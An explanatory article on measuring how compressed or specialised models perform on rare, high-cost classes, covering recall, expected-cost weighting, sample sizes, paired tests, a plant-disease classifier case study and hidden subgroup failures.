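# How small, specialised models perform on rare, high-cost inputs

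## Why average accuracy hides mistakes on rare inputs

A compact model is an AI model small enough to run with little computing power. Engineers make one by compressing a larger model (the original model) or by designing a small network from the start. Many compact models are also specialised, meaning that their makers trained or adapted them for a narrow set of classes or tasks, such as telling animal species apart in photographs.

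People mostly judge a small, specialised model by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy is an average over all inputs, so a class that makes up 1% of them can change it by at most one percentage point. A small model can therefore lose a third of its ability to detect a rare disease while its accuracy barely changes. Whether that matters depends on how serious a missed case is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

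### Skewed inputs

Inputs are skewed when a few classes make up most of them and many other classes are rare. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) uses 3.7 million North American wildlife camera images of 48 kinds of animal, and over half of the images show domestic cows. Conservationists care most about the rare animals, so the relevant measure is recall, the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly. If 100 pictures show a wild turkey and the model labels 70 of them correctly, its recall for wild turkeys is 70%. Liu and Burghardt report that an earlier network, which Tabak and colleagues trained on the same collection, reached about 86% accuracy overall, while its recall for under-represented species fell below 70%.

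A dataset can be heavily skewed even when no single class dominates it. In PlantNet300K, a collection of plant photographs, the largest class holds only 2.96% of the images, but the median class holds 0.01%, according to the figures in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026). Street tree images are even more skewed. The most common fifth of species supply 97.70% of the pictures in *StreetTree* (2026), and 3,333 species (about two in five) have ten pictures or fewer. Test sets often hide this skew because their makers tend to give every class the same number of examples, as *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out.

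For a chat model, the classes are kinds of request. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Some of the most important requests are far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

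A small percentage of a large user base can still be many people. If ChatGPT has 900 million users, 0.15% is over 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The article describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT for months while her parents, closest friend and therapist did not know how bad her struggles were. She died by suicide in February 2025. Anthropic found that troubling chats were similarly rare in its own product, with about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, according to The Decoder.

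### Why operators want smaller models, and how they get them

Small models use less memory and energy, respond faster and cost less to run. *Fast Video Classification via Adaptive Cascading of Deep Models* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2016) timed a face recogniser at 2,576 milliseconds per image on a server processor, and a cut-down version at 90. At that speed, the same server can handle 28 times as many images for the same rent. Accuracy fell visibly in this case, from 95.8% to 84.8%, but often the loss is not visible. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of small models that complete program code, compression cut one model from 14.19 to 4.36 GiB of memory, and its average test score fell by 0.61%.

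Energy savings are less dependable. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) found that every compressed set-up in its program-repair tests used more energy than the original model, by over 1,500% in the worst case, and that energy use rose with running time. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) found that on phones, a language model's original size and design affect speed and energy use more than later compression does. Operators who care about battery life should measure it rather than infer it from file size.

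Pruning, one of four main techniques for making models smaller, removes weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) set between 30% and 90% of the weights to zero during training, so that those weights contributed nothing to the output. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers, which suits standard hardware better than removing individual weights (*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, 2026).

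Quantisation keeps the weights but stores each with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the stored weights are less precise. Engineers can quantise a finished model or let the model adapt to the less precise weights during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes adapting during training as a way to substantially reduce the loss of accuracy.

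In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student usually trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all classes, say 70% coyote and 25% wolf, rather than on the final label alone, so it also learns which classes the teacher treats as similar.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of a particular job. Chat models, for instance, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and developers then fine-tune them on questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning alone specialises a model without shrinking it. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), low-rank methods, which replace a large grid of weights with the product of much smaller ones, are used for both efficient fine-tuning and compression. Engineers also combine the techniques, for example by distilling a model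 and then quantising it.

### Rare, hard and costly are different things

A class is rare if it makes up a small share of the inputs. An input is hard if models tend to get it wrong. A mistake is costly if it does far more harm than an ordinary one. Writers on compression constantly confuse these three properties, which leads to the wrong tests.

Hooker and colleagues collected the photographs on which pruned and unpruned networks typically gave different answers, and asked 85 people to describe a sample of these alongside unaffected photographs. Of the affected photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9%. One in five had a wrong or inadequate label. Even the unpruned network classified only about 40% of the affected photographs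 correctly, compared with 77% overall. The paper uses the phrase "long-tail of less frequent instances", but participants recorded how difficult the photographs were, not how often their classes occur.

Rare classes can be easy to classify. Liu and Burghardt capped each species at 100,000 images to even out their collection, and one of their networks then scored 99.22% on the 37 species they class as the tail, which rank in frequency between 5 frequent species and 6 with fewer than 20 images each. That score is somewhat inflated, because near-identical shots from one burst could land in both the training and the test images. The network's accuracy was 48.27% on pictures of nine of those tail species from a separate collection. It had been trained on these species, but the unfamiliar pictures made them hard to classify.

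Models tend to have more difficulty with rare classes because they have fewer examples of them to learn from. But how much harm a mistake does depends on the kind of mistake, not on how rare the class is. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives the example of a brain scan, where sending home a patient who has a tumour is much worse than ordering more tests for a patient who has none. Missing a tumour would be just as harmful in a clinic where half the scans show one, while mislabelling a rare street tree does little harm.

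Conversations about suicide are rare, high-cost inputs, and OpenAI tests its models on deliberately hard ones. An updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard in 91% of these test conversations, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI warns that the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% belong to a rare class, and missing a rare case costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. Suppose also that compressing the model makes it slightly better on the other inputs and much worse on the rare class.

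| | Original model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 9,900 other inputs | 98% | 98.2% |
| Recall on the 100 rare inputs | 90% | 60% |
| Errors on the other inputs | 198 | about 178 |
| Missed rare cases | 10 | 40 |
| Average accuracy | 97.92% | 97.82% |
| Total cost | 1,198 | about 4,178 |

Average accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, but missed cases quadruple and the total cost rises to about three and a half times what it was. Each class changes the average by its frequency times the change in its recall. The rare class makes up 1% of inputs and its recall falls by 30 points, which lowers the average by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. Accuracy on the other 99% rises by 0.2 points, which raises the average by 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.2 points. If accuracy on the other inputs had reached 98.4%, the average would have risen to 98.02%, even though the model would still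 have missed the same 30 extra cases, such as patients left undiagnosed.

*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that when 99% of the labels are the same, a model that ignores its input and always gives the more common answer has an error rate of just 1%. If we treat the 9,900 other inputs here as a single class, that model would score 99%, higher than both real models, without finding any of the rare cases.

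The remedy is to put the cost into the measure. Expected cost per input is a sum over classes:

expected cost = Σ (frequency of the class × error rate on the class × cost per error)

For the two models this gives:

- Original model: 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.1198
- Compact model: 0.99 × 0.018 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.40 × 100 = 0.4178

Multiplying by 10,000 inputs gives the totals in the table. Ferrer generalises the formula by giving each pairing of true class and decision its own cost, so a missed tumour and a false alarm can have different costs. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* also allows an entry for "unknown", for cases the model declines to decide.

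If every cost is set to 1, the formula reduces to each class's frequency times its error rate, summed over the classes. This sum is the overall error rate, and accuracy is one minus it. Anyone who chooses a model by average accuracy is therefore treating all mistakes as equally serious.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls of all classes, also weights errors implicitly. Ferrer shows that the weight of an error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the class. In the two-class example, balanced accuracy falls from 94% to 79.1%, which is a much clearer warning, and a missed rare case counts as much as 99 ordinary errors. That is close to the assumed 100 only by coincidence. For a class with a 0.05% share, like the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, a missed case would count as much as 1,999 ordinary errors, whether or not anyone thinks that figure is right.

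Ferrer advises working with experts in the task to set the costs behind a number like 100. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) warns, with a medical example, that a single ratio oversimplifies outcomes and ignores differences in what patients prefer. That objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to accuracy, which fixes the ratio at 1 regardless of the task. The choice between two models often doesn't depend on the exact ratio. In the earlier example, the original model has the lower total cost as soon as a missed rare case costs more than about two thirds as much as an ordinary error.

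### Worse at release, or worse later

One way a compact model can fail is by having a higher error rate on the rare class from the day it is released, as in the worked example. A test that reports recall for each class can catch this before release if it includes enough rare cases. A random sample of 10,000 chat messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts.

The other failure can happen without any change in the model, when the rare class becomes more common after release but each class looks the same as before (a class-mix shift). Suppose the rare class's share in the example rises from 1% to 5%. The compact model's cost per 10,000 inputs rises from about 4,178 to about 20,171. The original model's cost also rises, from 1,198 to 5,190, so comparing the two models at release would not have revealed the whole problem. As Ferrer points out, operators can calculate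 the new cost in advance by combining the error rates from an existing test with the class frequencies they expect in use.

The mix of requests a model receives can change substantially in two years. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's usage files up to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, technical help, which covers programming, maths and data analysis, fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests, while requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. For a small model tuned to the July 2024 mix, the share of media requests would have more than quadrupled. The categories may not have changed only in frequency, because the people sending requests changed too, and requests on the same topic may now look different. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also excludes business accounts and the company's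 coding tool, Codex, so some of the missing technical requests may have moved there.

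## Measuring accuracy on rare inputs

Because average accuracy says so little about rare inputs, a compact model needs a separate test on each class where mistakes are costly. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the high-cost classes and what a miss costs in each, compared with an ordinary error.
2. Set a pass mark for each class, such as "recall may fall by at most 3 percentage points".
3. Collect enough examples of each class to tell a pass from a fail.
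4. Run the original model and the exact file that users will receive on the same inputs.
5. Report the recall for each class, the number of examples behind it, and an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

The pass mark is set before the results are known because a team that has already seen a loss of seven points can usually find a reason to accept it. The relative costs of the errors help to set the mark. In the earlier example, where the rare class made up 1% of inputs and a miss cost 100, each point of recall lost adds 100 to the total cost of 10,000 inputs. The compact model made about 20 fewer ordinary errors, which would offset a loss of a fifth of a point.

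The test should use the exact file that will be released, because a model goes through several conversions between training and release. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) lists some of the things that can change the model's answers during these conversions, including a reordered class list, different image preparation and an operation that the new format does not support.

### How many rare examples a test needs

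Suppose a model labels all n examples of a rare class correctly. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero, because a model that misses a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of catching n in a row. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed to put the failure rate below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

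Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 rare examples without a single miss. If the class occurs once in 1,000 inputs, a random sample has to contain about 300,000 inputs to include that many, and someone has to label them all. Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts make up 0.05% of the total, so the sample would have to contain about 600,000. One miss raises the number of rare examples needed from 299 to 473, and two misses raise it to 628.

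Many tests are too small for the claims people base on them. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, is a common safety test for chat models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 73.1% chance of giving none across all 313. A test of 520 requests with no harmful answers shows only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

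The approximation 3/n is too pessimistic for very small samples. The smallest class in Ahmed and Abbas's collection has four test images, for which 3/n gives an upper bound of 75% on the miss rate and the exact formula gives 53%. Even by the exact formula, a model that classifies all four images correctly could still miss half of all cases in that class.

When there are some misses, an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives a range for the true miss rate. Ten misses in 100 examples give a 95% interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. The more familiar plus-or-minus formula assumes a bell curve, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a warning from emergency medicine that this assumption can fail for rare events. With no misses, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never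 misses.

All these bounds assume that the examples are independent and come from the inputs the model will receive in use. Ten frames of the same wild turkey, taken seconds apart, provide little more information than one.

### Finding the examples

Stratified sampling avoids most of the labelling. The tester sorts the inputs into classes, draws a chosen number from each, and measures each class separately. With 300 common and 300 rare inputs, the tester can measure both classes equally well. Pooling them would give a misleading overall error rate, so the tester weights each class's error rate by that class's share of inputs in actual use, as in the expected-cost formula.

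Stratified sampling works when the inputs already have labels, such as a hospital's archive of confirmed diagnoses. A log of chat messages usually has none. Importance sampling uses a cheap clue instead, such as a keyword filter, and draws the inputs that look promising more often. Each input then counts in proportion to how under-sampled it was:

weight w = probability of drawing the input in a plain random sample ÷ probability of drawing it in this one

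recall ≈ Σ (w × 1 if correct, 0 if missed) ÷ Σ w, over the true members of the class

Suppose a log holds a million messages, of which 500 belong to the rare class. A filter flags 10,000 messages, including 400 of the 500. The tester labels half of the flagged messages and 1% of the rest, 14,900 in all, and finds about 200 rare messages among the flagged ones and one among the rest. A plain random sample of that size would have contained about seven. Each labelled message represents two messages in the log if it was flagged and 100 if it was not.

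If the model catches 190 of the 200 flagged messages and misses the unflagged one, its estimated recall is 380 ÷ 500, or 76%. If it catches the unflagged one too, the estimate is 96%. A single message therefore moves the result by 20 points. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², these 201 messages provide only about as much information as 23 random ones. A better filter or more labelling of unflagged messages would make the estimate more reliable. Leaving out the unflagged messages would hide the problem, since the filter and the model probably both miss people who express distress in unusual words. The model under test is a poor choice of filter for the same reason.

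Developers can also create synthetic examples by altering real images, filling in templates or having a generative model write new cases. A failure on a realistic synthetic input is a real failure. Developers also know exactly what went into each input, so they can isolate a cause. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added a hospital tag or bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, more often to those showing an enlarged heart. A network trained on these images could learn to use the marks as a shortcut, and the researchers could measure how its accuracy differed between images with and without each mark.

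Synthetic examples can't establish how often a model misses real cases in use. Whoever generates the examples decides how many are easy and how many are hard, so 300 results without a miss only put an upper limit on the miss rate for the generator's output, which may be quite unlike real cases. Synthetic examples are good for finding failures, but showing that misses are rare requires real examples.

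### Choosing a measure

Recall has a counterpart, precision, which is the share of inputs given a label that really belong to that class. A model that labels every scan "tumour" has perfect recall and terrible precision. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only when both are high. Five measures built on these ideas are common in comparisons of compact and original models:

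| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the recalls of all classes | With 120 classes, a 60-point loss in one of them lowers it by half a point |
| Worst-class accuracy | The lowest recall of any class | Often depends on a handful of examples |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores of all classes | Changes with the class mix, because precision does |
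| Retention | Compact model's score on a group ÷ original model's score on it | Misleading when the original was close to guessing |
| Churn | Share of inputs on which the two models' labels differ | Includes harmless changes, such as one wrong label replacing another |

Worst-class accuracy exaggerates problems when classes have few test examples, as rare classes often do. If fifteen classes have ten test images each and the model's true recall is 95% in all of them, the chance that at least one class scores 80% or lower is 74%. The metric works better on a short list of high-cost classes with a few hundred examples each.

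The choice of measure can change which group appears to have declined more. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 80% in one group and from 30% to 25% in another. The first group has lost more points, 10 against 5, but it has kept 89% of its original recall, while the second has kept only 83%. Counting misses makes the first group look worse again, because its misses have doubled while the second group's have risen by 7%. For a decision about harm, the loss in points is the best guide, since each point is one extra miss per hundred cases and can be multiplied by the harm a miss causes. The share of recall kept is more useful for judging how much of an ability survived. Readers can calculate either measure if a report gives the scores before and after the drop.

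Scores also need a correction for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25%. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If the two groups above had taken such a test, the second would have fallen to chance, so its corrected retention would be 0% rather than 83%. The first group's would be 55 ÷ 65, or 85%. For balanced accuracy over 120 classes, chance is 0.83%, so the correction makes little difference.

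Churn, the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions, captures changes that cancel out in averages. A compact model can fix 100 of the original model's errors and introduce 100 new ones with no change in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues used such disagreements to find images that pruning affects. For a language model, the churn of an 8-bit version is a useful baseline.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

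Running both models on the same inputs removes a large source of noise, because any unusually difficult pictures in the test are given to both. Only the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is more accurate.

McNemar's test compares two models using only the inputs that exactly one of them gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these inputs is like a fair coin toss. Suppose that on 100 rare examples the original model alone is right on 32 and the compact model alone on 2. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 34 fair tosses is less than one in a million. If every disagreement favours the original, five give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and six give 0.031. A class with four test images therefore can't produce a significant result, even if the original gets all four right and the compact model gets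 none.

The test gives a p-value but doesn't estimate the size of the accuracy loss. Testers use the paired bootstrap for that. They draw test inputs at random, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, and calculate the difference in accuracy between the two models on it. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval. Drawing separately within each class keeps the rare classes at their original size. The method fails for very small classes. If a class has only four images and both models classify all of them correctly, every resample shows a difference of zero, so the interval has no width.

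A model should pass only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for its change in accuracy is within the allowed loss. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a small test can miss even a large loss. If the limit is a 3-point fall, an interval from −2 to +1 passes and one from −6 to +1 fails, although neither shows a significant loss. This rule also gives developers a reason to collect more examples, since a larger test makes it easier for a good model to pass.

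Testing many classes creates false alarms. With 120 classes and a threshold of 0.05, we would expect up to six to appear worse by chance even if nothing had changed. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To count as worse, a class would then need at least 13 disagreements, all in the original model's favour. Many rare classes have too few images to reach that number.

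The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. As *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position r with a threshold of q × r ÷ (number of tests), where q is the share of false findings the tester will tolerate. The tester then keeps every result up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

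These corrections suit a search for classes that got worse, but they aren't needed when every high-cost class must pass its own test before release. If a class is worse than its pass mark allows, it will pass a correctly designed test at most 5% of the time, however many other classes there are. Correcting for false alarms here would make harmful losses easier to miss.

### CropCop, a worked example

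Ahmed and Abbas followed much of this procedure with a classifier that sorts plant photographs into 120 classes of disease and health. They began with 117,546 images from an existing collection and found 3,233 duplicate or near-duplicate pairs split between the training, validation and test folders. A model could have scored well by memorising those images. Ahmed and Abbas removed duplicates and bad images, then divided the remaining 109,107 again so that no known duplicates were in different folders. The largest class has 4,248 images and the smallest has 28, a ratio of 151.7.

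The researchers used a fine-tuned image network, DINOv3 ConvNeXt-Tiny, as their reference model. They trained a smaller network, MobileNetV4, with guidance from a teacher model, quantised it to 8 bits and exported it as a 22.6 MiB file in a format for phones. They chose among three ways of quantising it on the validation images, using a quality threshold set beforehand. One candidate failed despite being slightly more accurate than one that passed. They then ran the exported file itself on all 16,363 test images and compared it with the reference using 2,000 paired bootstrap samples.

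| | Reference | Final file | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.51% | 98.46% | −0.05 | −0.21 to +0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.68% | 96.20% | −0.48 | −1.10 to +0.11 |
| Macro-F1 | 96.87% | 96.23% | −0.64 | −1.24 to −0.05 |
| Mean recall, classes with 1,000 or more training images | 98.58% | 98.71% | +0.13 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Mean recall, classes with 100–199 training images | 93.09% | 90.27% | −2.82 | −5.67 to +0.06 |
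| Mean recall, classes with under 100 training images | 89.37% | 87.27% | −2.10 | −5.72 to +1.30 |
| Mean recall, fruit labels | 85.94% | 78.97% | −6.97 | −12.41 to −1.71 |

The two models have almost the same accuracy. They gave different labels to 240 images, a churn of 1.5%. The reference alone was right on 105 of these, the final file alone on 97, and both were wrong on the other 38. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.622, so there is no sign of a difference in overall accuracy.

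The losses are concentrated in classes with few training images and in those whose label contains the word "fruit", such as "mango_disease_fruit". The paper's class list has eleven "fruit" labels, with 264 test images in total, or 1.6% of the test set, so a seven-point fall in this group barely changes the average. A non-significant result shouldn't count as a pass. For the classes with under 100 training images, the interval includes zero but also a loss of more than five points, so they would fail a 3-point limit.

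The fruit result needs to be confirmed on a new set of fruit photographs. Ahmed and Abbas, who call the finding exploratory, chose the fruit labels after looking at the errors. Anyone who searches through enough errors will find some group with low accuracy, and the interval doesn't account for that search.

Scores for individual classes are even less certain. Fifteen of the 120 classes have fewer than 20 test images. The F1 score for diseased bananas fell from 0.78 to 0.60, but that drop is based on only 11 images. The score for the generic class "plant_healthy" rose from 0.76 to 0.88.

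Most of the loss came with the switch to a smaller network, not with quantisation. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.44 points between the reference and the small network at full precision, and by another 0.05 when the small network was quantised to 8 bits. Exporting it changed six labels out of 16,363. Comparing only the 8-bit file with its full-precision version would therefore have missed most of the damage. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new design from that of the way it was trained, and each network was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

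Nobody has tested the model in the field or on a phone. The test images come from the same pool as the training images, and simple clues in those images can reveal the label. A classifier given only the borders and framing of the pictures was right 23.74% of the time, and one given 16-by-16-pixel versions was right 30.59% of the time, compared with 0.83% for guessing. Pictures of a disease often come from one source with its own style, so accuracy on a farmer's photographs could be much lower.

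### Rare groups without a label of their own

Recall for a class is an average, so it can hide poor results on a rare, dangerous group within the class that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist on the team reviewed the mistakes of a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

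About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a chest drain, so the network could do well by recognising the drain. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one) was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not show how much worse the network performed on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

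That discovery came from reading through errors, which works only if someone notices the pattern. Another method is to choose finer labels in advance and apply them to the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture detector. Its overall recall was 98.1%, but its recall was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for one uncommon type. Even this careful study had only 38 subtle fractures among its 643. Finer labels also help only with groups that an expert thinks to label.

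The third way is to use software to look for groups. The simplest version clusters images by how the network represents them, then checks whether any cluster has an unusual number of errors. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a person comparing the two would have had a good clue that the network did worse on images without drains. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

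More elaborate methods do better but are far from reliable. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods in *CB-SLICE*, using image collections with known problem groups, such as landbirds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the closest match each method found and counted how many of the match's ten most typical images belonged to the known group. The table gives the average share for ordinary image networks.

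| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Simple clustering (k-means) | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

Konforti and colleagues were promoting a rival method of their own. It has no result here because it needs a special type of network. Benchmarks for these tools have problems too. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined a popular collection of 886 test cases and found that the model did better than its average on some of the supposed problem groups.

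In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified form of Domino on real medical data without planted faults. They trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, then used this method to divide 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and recall from 10% to 98%. The ranges were narrower across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, with accuracy from 80% to 94% and recall from 39% to 60%.

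Part of that wider range comes from the method. The software used the network's own predictions to form the groups, so images that the network labelled positive tended to end up together. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network labelled nearly every heart enlarged. It correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the healthy ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. A simple list of positive predictions would have partly revealed this weakness. The groups with very low recall are more worrying for patients. In one made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the network found only about 10% of enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 10 points either way.

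In their earlier work on skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 738 images on which accuracy was 5%. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Someone who ranks groups from least to most accurate would put this one first, possibly above a smaller group in which the model misses cancers.

A search through many groups will also find some on which the model did badly by chance, as with the fruit labels. Repantis and colleagues recommend choosing candidates on one half of the data and checking them on the other. When they tested a language model on long documents, questions with one property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first half, but only 5 points lower in the second. The check confirmed none of the properties they had listed in advance on either of two public benchmarks. Their samples were small,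 though, and in simulations the check confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Failing to confirm a weakness in a group is therefore weak evidence that the model handles that group well.

Someone then has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret these tools, found that different users gave different explanations for the same group. A description that fits most of the images can still be wrong about the cause, because the model may do well on other images that fit the description.

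Some groups are hard to find by clustering. Networks learn to ignore details that don't help with their task, such as scanner settings, so images with a scanner fault may not form a cluster in the network's own features (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). Domino partly avoids this problem by taking features from a second, general-purpose network. Instead of clustering, Li, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026) predict missing facts, such as a patient's age band or the image quality, from the image itself and correct the predictions using a small labelled set. Their method skips groups below a minimum size, including the rarest, because the estimates would be too unstable.

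Evaluators can also look for unusual inputs without knowing which answers are wrong. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, scored each image by how often training images of the predicted class had activated the same artificial neurons near the network's output. Among handwritten digits, the 356 with unusually low scores had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 0.87% overall. Volunteers who compared low-scoring and high-scoring fours noticed that the low-scoring ones often had a closed, triangular top, which only 6% of the fours in the training set had. The score was less informative for photographs of cats and dogs, where errors were about twice as common among images with unusually low scores.

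These studies all looked for groups on which a single model does badly. A developer who compresses a model needs to know where the compressed version does worse than the original, and can run the same searches on the inputs that only the original got right. Ahmed and Abbas's test had 105 such inputs, too few to divide into many groups and still have enough left to check the result.

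## Training a small model for the most frequent classes

Ahmed and Abbas's plant classifier still had to distinguish all 120 classes. Developers can save much more computing power by training a small model only for the classes that will appear most often in its inputs.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and class k occurs in proportion to 1/k, so the second class is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. The 100 most common classes then cover this share of the inputs:

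(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) = 5.19 ÷ 7.49 ≈ 69%

A model that recognises those 100 classes perfectly and ignores the other 900 is right 69% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 10%. With a steeper skew, where class k occurs in proportion to 1/k², the same 100 classes cover 99.5% of inputs, so the model would be right 99.5% of the time with the same balanced accuracy.

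### Why small networks learn frequent patterns first

A small network tends to specialise in this way even without being designed to. To explain this, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a prediction task consists of separate skills, such as adding numbers or recalling a fact, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. ("Quantization" here refers to these separate skills, not to storing weights in fewer bits.) They also assume that the share of inputs that need the k-th most frequent skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where a larger α means a steeper skew. Learning the most frequent skill reduces the average error most, so an optimally trained network learns the skills in order of frequency.

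If every skill takes up C of the network's N weights, the network has room for about N ÷ C skills and fails on inputs that need any of the others:

- skills learned: n ≈ N ÷ C
- remaining error: proportional to the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α

The researchers tested this on 500 artificial puzzles with α = 0.4. In each puzzle, a network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd number. Wider networks solved more of the puzzles, roughly from most to least common. At these puzzle frequencies, a network that could learn only the 250 most common puzzles would lack the skill for just 2.3% of inputs.

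This argument does not depend on the cost of a mistake. A skill that matters only for a rare, high-cost input has low priority in training unless the developer gives it more weight or more examples.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a small model's word predictions by the skill each seemed to require. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Predictions for most words improved gradually across several model sizes, which doesn't look like models gaining one skill at a time. The researchers say their riskiest assumption was probably that all learning is discrete.

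Researchers still use the theory, but they dispute much of it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint rule for model size and amount of data, and assumes that repeating the same text does not teach a model new rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the error falls with more training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead predicts the effect of more data from measurable properties of the language.

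Another criticism, made in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), is that the theory treats skills as independent. In experiments on an artificial task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that networks sometimes needed broad training data to learn a narrow skill, because it built on other skills. Training a model only on the frequent classes can therefore make it worse at those classes too.

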